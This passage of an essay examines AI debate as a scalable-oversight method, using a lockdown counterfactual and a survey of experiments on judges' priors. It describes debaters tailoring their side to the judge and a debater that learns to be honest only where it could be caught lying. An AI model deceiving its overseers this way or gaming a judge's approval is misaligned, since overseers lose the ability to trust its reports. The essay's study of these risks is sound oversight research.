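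In the debates, the four models argued both for and against their own beliefs, and all were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Persuasiveness was measured by Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses as in chess.

The two findings seem to imply opposite strategies. A model that switches sides to please the judge gives up the advantage of arguing for its own belief. If that advantage were large enough, training for persuasiveness would teach debaters to argue for what they believe, roughly as the inventors of AI debate hoped.

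The models chose their sides to suit the judge described to them and kept addressing that judge during the debate, but the actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective instead of playing the part. A debater who appealed to a vindictive judge's love of revenge was therefore addressing a judge who might not share it. Carro and colleagues didn't measure whether switching sides works on a judge who holds the views described.

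Debaters may have won more often when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge already agreed with them, not because they were sincere. The judge tended to choose the same answer to a question no matter which models were debating it. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question agreed when the debaters spoke simultaneously, and 85.9% did when they took turns. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs were largely responsible. AI models often give similar answers to moral questions, so the side that a debater believed may often have been the side that the judge already preferred. Some of the dilemmas also have one side that is easier to defend, which would have the same effect.

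Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that a model may need more elaborate arguments to defend a position it doesn't hold, as people do when they lie, though they doubt that the comparison with human psychology applies.

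When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second, significantly in five of the six model pairings. This fits the theory in which a later speaker can offer a better story, but the second debater's advantage could also come from having the last word.

### What training on the judge's approval rewards

Suppose developers train a debater on 1,000 debates about the lockdown question, each with a different judge. The judge leans towards the order model in 600 debates and towards the visible-deaths model in the other 400, and no argument changes a judge's mind. The opponent always takes the other side. Suppose also that the true answer is "no", although nobody can check it.

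| What the debater does | Debates won |
|---|---|
| Gives the true answer, "no" | 400 |
| Always says "yes" | 600 |
| Guesses which way the judge leans, correctly 90% of the time, and agrees | 900 |

Winning is the only reward, so training favours the debater who predicts the judge, and knowing the judge's causal model helps a great deal with that. If the true answer were "yes", the honest debater would win 600 debates, but the one who predicts the judge would still win 900. Knowing the truth about England helps a debater win here only if it also helps to predict the judge.

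Because both lockdown models fit the record, a debater can tell one judge that people change their behavior because of orders and another that they change it because of the news, and support either story with accurate figures.

A judge could presumably check the answers to most training questions, and honesty could be the best strategy on those. That honesty might carry over to questions that nobody can check. But a capable debater could learn to tell the two kinds of question apart and be honest only where a judge could catch it lying.

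Using several judges with different views makes tailoring harder, as long as they all hear the same debate. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants two people to invest in a fund. Pat thinks there is a 20% chance that the fund is good, Oscar thinks there is a 40% chance, and each will invest if the broker can raise this above 50%. By talking to them separately and telling each a different story, the broker can raise Pat to 57% and Oscar to about 63%. No single story persuades both, because any story modest enough for Oscar to accept leaves Pat at 38% or below, and Oscar rejects a stronger one because it fits the evidence worse than what he already believes. But if a majority vote decides a debate, the debater can aim the story at the larger group of judges.

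Carro and colleagues' method could also test for tailoring. Before a debate, the developers could ask one copy of the debater which side it would defend in front of a judge who thinks people follow orders, and ask another copy the same question about a judge who thinks they don't. If the copies choose different sides, the choice is evidence about the judge, not about England. The test wouldn't work on a debater trained only with judges who shared one causal model, because it could have learned that model and would defend it to any judge.

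## Whether shared evidence and cruxes can narrow the dispute

So far Alice and Bob have had only England's daily counts as evidence. Real debaters could bring in evidence from elsewhere. Two models that are observationally equivalent on those counts will usually make different predictions about something else, and a judge can sometimes check those predictions.

### Evidence from outside the record

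Alice could start with New Zealand as a comparable case. It went into lockdown late on 25 March 2020, four days before its first death from the virus, and people stayed at home almost at once. The order model predicts this, whereas the visible-deaths model seems to predict that most people would carry on as normal until the deaths began. Bob can reply that New Zealanders had been watching deaths in Italy on television for weeks. But so had the English, and if deaths abroad were enough to frighten people in Auckland, they may have been enough to frighten people in Leeds on 16 March. To keep his model, Bob has to either count deaths abroad, which helps Alice, or argue that the two countries are different.

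Debaters can also look for natural experiments, in which chance determines who gets the treatment, roughly as in a randomised trial. For example, two neighbouring districts with similar epidemics might have issued their orders a week apart because one council happened to meet on a Monday. Debaters can also test the mechanism directly: a survey from that March might have asked people why they were staying in, and records of hurricane evacuations show whether people leave when told to or only once they can see the storm.

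An archive may hold relevant records that nobody has read. *Predicting The Past* (2026) discusses retrodiction tournaments, which test people's predictions about the past. A debate could do the same: before anyone opens a box of diaries from March 2020, Alice and Bob would each predict how many of the writers mention the government's instructions and how many mention the deaths. Neither could then fit a story to the diaries, as the startup persuader did with the entrepreneur's record. The diaries would have to be new to the debaters, and an AI model may have been trained on much of the archive.

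### Why a rival would disclose it

Each debater would prefer to leave out whatever hurts their own side, but the other debater has a reason to supply it. In the standard version of this argument, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision maker who depends on interested parties will end up with all the relevant information. They assumed that the parties can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision maker can verify anything they present.

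A judge can sometimes infer what withheld evidence shows without hearing from an opposing debater. Suppose a single AI, arguing for "yes" in a consultancy, tells the judge about New Zealand but never mentions the survey. If the judge knows that the survey exists and that the AI wants a "yes", the judge can infer that the survey favours "no". A judge has to know about the survey already to infer anything from the AI's silence.

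Two opposed debaters can help this less informed judge. Suppose Alice argues for "yes", and a judge who had seen everything the debaters know would agree with her. If the actual judge is heading for "no", Alice can win by presenting all the evidence, so the debate can't end in "no" if she plays well. By the same reasoning, Bob wins whenever the full evidence favours him. The judge never has to work out why a debater kept quiet. Milgrom and Roberts warn that competition is not enough in general for an unsophisticated or badly informed decision maker, so it matters that the debaters are opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the requirement by saying that, in each state of the world, some sender must want that state to be known.

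A zero-sum debate comes close to meeting this condition. The argument also requires both debaters to know the same evidence, and two copies of one AI model probably do. However, Alice needs enough room to present all the evidence, and she has no reason to correct a judge who already agrees with her far too confidently. This kind of disclosure leads the judge to the verdict that the full evidence supports, but it does not make the judge's confidence accurate.

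The requirement that evidence be verifiable matters more for counterfactuals. Alice can prove when New Zealand's order took effect, but not that the English would have obeyed one on 16 March. The argument applies to evidence about the counterfactual, but not to the counterfactual itself or, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's work on rival persuaders showed, to interpretations. Competition can be very good at bringing out facts without helping to establish what they mean.

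### A crux worked through

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the crux is whether people cut their contacts at once in places where the order came before any visible deaths. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone accepts that the probability that people did so is 0.8 if the order model is right and 0.2 if the visible-deaths model is right. Alice and Bob look and find that people did cut their contacts at once.

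The judge who started at 0.7 now gives the order model a probability of

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90,

and the judge who started at 0.3 gives it

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

Both judges now say "yes". The counterfactual is still unresolved, but the debate has changed a verdict for a good reason, so the claim that debate can only expose inconsistencies is too strong.

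Both judges also had a reason to want the evidence before they knew which way it would point. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people have different priors, each expects better evidence to move the other, on average, closer to their own prior. The judge at 0.7 thinks early obedience is 62% likely, and so expects the other judge to move from 0.30 to 0.43 on average. The judge at 0.3 thinks it is only 38% likely, and so expects the first judge to drop from 0.70 to 0.57 on average.

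The same optimism can lead debaters to disclose less evidence when disclosure has a drawback for them. If Alice expects Bob's evidence to bring the judge round to her view anyway, she gains less by presenting her own. Kartik and colleagues find that, under some conditions, senders then disclose less when others disclose more, and adding another sender can leave the receiver worse off. Disclosure has such a drawback in a debate with a limit on statements, since every exhibit uses up space.

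The calculation assumed that the other places resemble England. Suppose instead that each judge gives this only even odds, and that if the places don't resemble England, what happened there was equally likely (0.5) under either model. The probability of the evidence under the order model becomes

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65,

and under the visible-deaths model it becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.9.

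| Probability of the order model | Judge who starts at 0.7 | Judge who starts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.70 (yes) | 0.30 (no) |
| After it, if the places certainly resemble England | 0.90 (yes) | 0.63 (yes) |
| After it, if there are even odds that they do | 0.81 (yes) | 0.44 (no) |

The second judge, with even odds, accepts every fact Alice has produced and still says "no". The judges' different priors about the order model matter because the evidence is too weak to overcome them, and its strength depends on another prior, about resemblance.

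The debaters can then argue about resemblance. The second judge switches to "yes" once the probability of resemblance passes two thirds. Starting from even odds, the judge would need evidence that is more than twice as likely if the places resemble England than if they don't. Alice might show that people in those places and in England had responded almost identically to earlier health advice. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people who respond alike to advice also respond alike to orders, which is another judgement about resemblance. The debaters sometimes run out of evidence before they reach a claim that everyone accepts.

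Finding more places helps only up to a point. Suppose Alice finds enough to leave no doubt that people there always obey early. If these places resemble England, the order model must be right. If they don't, the finding has a probability of 0.5 under either model. With even odds on resemblance, the finding's likelihood is 0.75 under the order model and 0.25 under the other, and the two judges reach 0.88 and 0.56. A judge who started at 0.2 would reach 0.43 and stay there however many more places Alice found, because doubt about whether the places resemble England limits how far the evidence can move anyone.

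### Theories that choose their own evidence

So far the two judges agree about how closely the places resemble England, but real people may let their answer to the main question influence that judgement.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern in two studies published in 1998 as *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. He asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, moments when history supposedly almost changed course. In one study, the experts tended to reject close calls that threatened their preferred explanation of the past. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence was robust, for example, has a motive to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war. Tetlock called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence.

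The other study looked at experts whose forecasts had failed. They tended to accept claims that the predicted outcome had nearly happened, which let them defend the forecast as almost right. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who more strongly preferred simple explanations and settled answers.

These habits can be rational. An expert with good independent grounds for a theory should be suspicious of a story that contradicts it, just as a judge with a strong prior should. But because of these habits, a debater can't count on people to assess a case's relevance before they draw the conclusion.

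This can drive judges further apart. Suppose the judge who favours the order model is 90% sure that the other places resemble England, and the judge who favours the visible-deaths model is only 25% sure. The same evidence raises the first judge's probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.89 and the second's from 0.30 to 0.37, so the gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 52.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

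Tetlock later worked on a much longer project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to work out what evidence would change each side's views. It followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, had disagreed widely about the danger from AI and barely persuaded each other.

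The new project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and tried to generate cruxes.

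The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance of catastrophe and ended with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but the project didn't cause all of that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the response of governments and the public to AI risk shortly after GPT-4 came out.

The researchers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers worked out the probability of catastrophe that each forecast implied if the answer was "no".

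| Possible development | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
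| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

These are group medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people. The question about evaluators was the best of the cruxes expected to bring the sides together. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5.35%. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but by the participants' own forecasts, such news should hardly have changed their views.

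Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Evidence that would change one side's mind often wouldn't affect the other. Concerned participants would have become much less worried if respected alignment researchers had changed their minds, while the median sceptic's view wouldn't have changed. Many sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour before giving weight to theoretical arguments.

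Part of the problem is that confident people have to expect most evidence not to move them much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that expectations influenced how participants read the questions. Told to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that only technically fits the wording. They could then agree that the crux resolved "yes" while having different events in mind.

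The researchers traced some of the disagreement to the sides' starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. This looks much like the lockdown judges' disagreement over New Zealand, since both groups know the history but disagree about which part of it AI resembles.

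The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* does not show that cruxes never work, because the organisers chose its 22 participants for their strong disagreement, and none was an uncommitted judge. The main question was also a forecast, so later events will bear on it, although most of its near-term cruxes don't resolve until 2030. The paper leaves open how far people should trust whichever side does better on those cruxes about the risk up to 2100. The answer will again depend on resemblance, in this case how closely forecasting a few years ahead resembles forecasting most of a century ahead.

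Scientists who run joint studies with their opponents describe somewhat more movement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported updating, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but some learned where each theory applied. One said the studies had shown "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine" does. For the lockdown, that would mean finding out which kinds of places fit the order model and which fit the visible-deaths model. A judge could then ask which kind England was, a question with more evidence bearing on it.

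### AI consultants who may change their minds

Debaters with fixed sides have no reason to admit that a crux has gone against them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol that lets them concede. Two AI models, which the researchers call consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree:

1. Each reads the other's argument and picks out the crux, such as a disputed premise or a doubtful step.
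2. Each reconsiders, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument, and they repeat the process until they agree or have taken five turns.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers compared this with a debate in which neither model could change sides. They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant had started with the right answer. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were much weaker and answered 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own.

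| What the judge saw | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and consultants. This is good evidence that forcing models to defend an answer can hide information from a weak judge. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

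In the collaborative version, however, the accuracy came almost entirely from the consultants. They reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The stronger consultant in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which consultant was stronger would have done slightly better on average by adopting its initial answers.

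Consultants can also persuade each other of something false, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was right only 38.6% of the time after the consultants, GPT-4o and Claude, had conferred. It would have been right 58.0% of the time by reading their separate arguments. The judge nearly always accepted what the consultants agreed on, so they must have settled on a wrong answer about six times in ten, even though one of them had started with the right one.

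The consultants' confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They rated it as high, medium or low, which the researchers counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. On that scale, a highly confident answer has a squared error of about 0.06 if it is right and 0.56 if it is wrong. The models' average squared error was between 0.07 and 0.14 when they kept or adopted the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when they kept or adopted the wrong one, so they were evidently quite confident in both cases.

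The researchers could identify the traps because every question had a reference answer. They didn't test questions that nobody can answer, and they assumed that the consultants were honest. If two consultants agreed that an earlier lockdown would have halved deaths, nobody could check whether they had found the truth or fallen into a trap. A judge who accepted their agreement would set aside their own prior but might adopt one that both models had picked up from similar training data.

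Failing to agree might therefore be the more useful outcome when a counterfactual can't be resolved. If the consultants had reported that the answer depends entirely on whether New Zealand resembles England, the judge would have known which question to examine. But the experiment scored only the judge's final answer, so it doesn't show how well models can identify such a crux.

### When a crux narrows the dispute and when it moves it

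Asking both judges in advance what they would conclude from each possible result often shows whether a crux will help. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of an ideal crux. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous acceleration in economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree almost entirely about whether the acceleration will happen, so finding out would end their disagreement.

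The lockdown judges, by contrast, may already agree on what happened in New Zealand, or may be able to settle it quickly. If they are certain that the places where orders came first resemble England, the evidence narrows the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 27, whichever way it turns out, and the result in the example moves both of them past one half. If they give even odds that those places resemble England, the gap narrows only to 37 points.

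A crux narrows a dispute when people can check it and broadly agree on what each answer would imply. It helps most if they expected different answers. If they agree on the facts but not on the implications, they are left disputing how those facts bear on the original question. That can still be progress if the new dispute is easier to investigate. For example, people can check records to see whether New Zealanders and the English had similar jobs, homes and trust in government, and a judge who learns that they did has a better reason to treat New Zealand as a guide to England.

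But if Bob accepts all of those similarities and still says that the English would have waited to see deaths at home before obeying, then asking whether New Zealand resembles England is another way of asking whether the English would have obeyed on 16 March. More cases from abroad can't settle that for him, because he can accept what happened in each one and deny that it applies to England.

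## What experiments show about judges who start with a belief

Bayes' rule determines how much a judge should change their belief when they hear evidence. Real judges may keep their first answer however good the evidence is, or drop it as soon as someone argues confidently against it. Experimenters can find out which of these happens by recording what judges believe before a debate and then checking their verdicts against known answers.

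### Judges with no opinion to change

The early experiments mostly avoided judges' prior beliefs. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly experienced student debaters to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates. They picked it in 74% of consultancies, where a single person argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

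The judges couldn't guess the plots of obscure stories, so they began with almost no opinion. In 91% of the debates, the judge's starting probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues caution that they didn't test debate on people with strong existing views. But even with these judges, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

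*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. In some sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. On those questions, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone, though judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On questions where the debaters had no private source, such as mathematics and logic problems, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from giving judges evidence they lacked.

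Debate can also help a judge who already has all the evidence, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones as mistakes. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking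 them.

A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that input. If Bob objects that the English would have ignored an order on 16 March, the judge has no comparable way to check the objection. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to subjects where no such check exists.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

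In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans about it and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had already marked true or false by consulting scientific papers. One was "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." A judge first said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, with a chance to ask questions, and answered again. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, a consultant argued for the right answer half the time. Debaters and consultants could cite both reliable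 sources and misinformation, but the judges couldn't open the sources.

Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| Share of correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

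Judges' final accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher with debate than with a lone consultant, a statistically significant difference. The advantage was about 15 points among mainstream judges, also significant, and 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not significant (p = 0.2). Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage was larger among mainstream judges because the lone consultant made them less accurate.

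The two groups also started out almost equally accurate. A judge's general view of the pandemic had little effect on how they judged a specific claim, since someone can be sure that masks work and still not know whether a cloth mask filters less than a surgical one. Comparing the groups is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a prior that points the wrong way.

A better test is whether judges correct a wrong first answer. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that mainstream judges corrected 43% of their wrong first answers after debate and 42% after consultancy. But they abandoned 36% of their right first answers after consultancy, compared with 13% after debate. Having an opponent therefore helped these judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers.

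The judge's confidence in their first answer also made a difference.

| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40 to 70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70 to 100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

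At every level of confidence, judges abandoned significantly fewer right answers in debates than in consultancies, but the rate at which they corrected wrong answers did not differ significantly between the two. Within the debates, the share of errors that judges corrected fell from about three fifths to a third as their confidence rose. Bayes' rule predicts such a decline. To reach even odds, a judge who is 90% sure of a wrong answer needs evidence nine times as probable under the right one, while a judge who is 60% sure needs evidence only 1.5 times as probable.

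Debate also made the judges' confidence somewhat more accurate. Their average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, whereas consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges did worse than that before the debates and only a little better afterwards.

Part of debate's lead over consultancy may come from who the judges were. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more practised and probably more careful judges. This matters less when measuring how much judges improved during a debate, because each judge is compared with themselves.

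### People with a mistaken picture of the science

Carro, Mester and colleagues, who had tested whether AI debaters switch sides to please a judge, later ran a study in which prior beliefs had more influence. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't followed. They first asked each participant a general question about the development, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked a more specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

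The general belief makes one specific answer more plausible. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will doubt that a government banned them. The lockdown judges are in a similar position, since their beliefs about how people generally behave determine what they think an earlier order would have done.

After answering, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, 92 people judged a debate alone.

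| General belief | Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The overall improvement was significant (p = .028), but neither group's improvement was significant on its own. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

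These judges' improvement doesn't seem to come from guessing again, although guessing would have raised their average because they began below 50%. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) switched to the wrong one. If people had been guessing, both groups would have switched at similar rates.

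The prior still mattered after the debate. The accuracy gap between people with right and wrong general beliefs shrank from about 42 percentage points to 26, and those with a wrong belief still answered wrongly more often than not. They had read a debate about a documented fact, in which one side defended the truth in three turns of up to 100 words. A longer debate might have moved them further.

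### Whether a correction carries over

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes a judge's wider view or only their answer to the question debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. For example, someone who read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

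If corrections carry over from one question to another, debaters could improve the judge's causal model by arguing about questions the judge can check, such as how New Zealanders behaved in March 2020. The judge would still rely on their own model, now improved, to answer the counterfactual, which nobody can check.

Judges were 50.6% accurate on the first question before the debate and 58.4% accurate on the related question after it. The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% that judges reached on questions they had seen debated. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the uncertainty range for the difference between the two versions ran from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the results are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

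The researchers also used their existing data to study group decisions. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Both improvements were significant (p = .028).

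Judges' priors still affected the verdict when judges voted as a group. With weighted votes, groups were right 86.1% of the time after the debate if most members had started with the right general belief, and 44.4% of the time if most had started with the wrong one. The choice of jurors therefore matters if developers want to use juries as a safeguard. Having real groups of people discuss the debate afterwards didn't make them more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

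Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in these debates. Of the judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% were right, rising to 75.0% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. As in Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started out less confident seemed to benefit more from debate, but the difference here was small and not significant.

### AI judges with an assigned belief

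Developers would also like to use AI judges, since human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues put the same debates before eight AI models. Three were small open models clearly weaker than the debaters, and the other five were closer to the debaters in ability. When the models judged without instructions about what to believe, debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.8% to 90.4%, and significantly lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant (p = .068).

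The researchers then told models to hold a right or a wrong general belief, and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so to some extent. With a wrong belief, it gave the right specific answer 3.5% of the time before the debate and 20.2% afterwards. In three-judge panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, copies with a right belief and copies with a wrong one moved further apart after reading the same debate. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% for those with a right belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% for those with a wrong one.

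Instructing a model to believe something is a poor substitute for actual belief, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had trouble following two conflicting instructions. They also suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already has. If that is right, debate may help less with counterfactuals, where the judge may already know every fact that the debaters can cite.

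Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates more accurately when they gave it the backgrounds and opinions of their human participants. It was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% without any assigned opinions. GPT-4o did about as well, at 78.5%, when the debaters also knew the judge's opinions, so the chance to tailor arguments to the judge did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. But in every debate, one debater argued for a true claim and had sources to support it.

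### Every question had an answer

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose questions whose answers they already knew, and usually ones on which a debater could cite evidence. Rahman and colleagues required every claim to contain facts that could be verified in reliable sources. They also recorded whether participants thought stay-at-home measures had helped prevent the spread of COVID-19, which is close to the lockdown question, but they used that opinion to describe the judge, not as a claim to debate.

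Carro and colleagues explain that the subjects on which people have the strongest prior beliefs, such as divisive political questions, often have no agreed answer, so nobody can measure whether a judge became more accurate. An experimenter could still measure whether the judge's mind changed. The group plans to study such questions separately.

When people saw evidence and heard an opponent test it, a fair number gave up a wrong answer, and most of those with a right answer kept it. This is good evidence that people don't simply vote for what they already believe. The judges in the New Zealand example did the same when the evidence was strong enough. But we can't infer from these results what judges do once Alice and Bob agree on all the evidence and still disagree about 16 March.

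Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the debaters' methods. The most common by far was presenting conflicting evidence, which both models detected in about two thirds of cases. Without evidence to present, debaters would have to rely more on other methods, some of which work regardless of the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that slanted presentation moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side it favoured, whichever side was right.

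When judges lack evidence, they might keep their priors, as they should under Bayes' rule, or they might become more confident for no good reason, as people did after hearing from a single consultant. To distinguish these responses, researchers need a counterfactual that the judge can't check but the experimenter can.

### Running the other branch

A simulation can supply one. Nobody can rerun the spring of 2020, but anyone with a simulated country can save a copy of it, change one decision and run it again. An experiment on the lockdown question might go like this:

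1. The experimenters build a simulated country and toss a coin to decide whether its residents behave as in the order model or the visible-deaths model.
2. They run the spring with an order on 23 March, after saving a copy of the country as it stood on 15 March.
3. The judge reads the record and gives a probability that an order on 16 March would have cut deaths by at least 30%.
4. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers, and the judge gives a new probability.
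5. The experimenters go back to the saved copy, move the order to 16 March, run the spring again and count the deaths.

They would repeat this with many countries and with judges who lean each way. In half the countries, the record would include a few towns where the order happened to come before any visible deaths. Debaters could use those towns as evidence, and judges with different priors should end up closer together and be right more often. In the other half, the order and the deaths would always arrive together, as they did in simplified England.

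In that second half, no argument from the record could make judges more accurate on average, so the thing to watch would be their confidence. Suppose a judge starts at 70% for "yes" in every country. The true answer is "yes" in half of them, so the judge's Brier score is

0.5 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.045 + 0.245 = 0.29.

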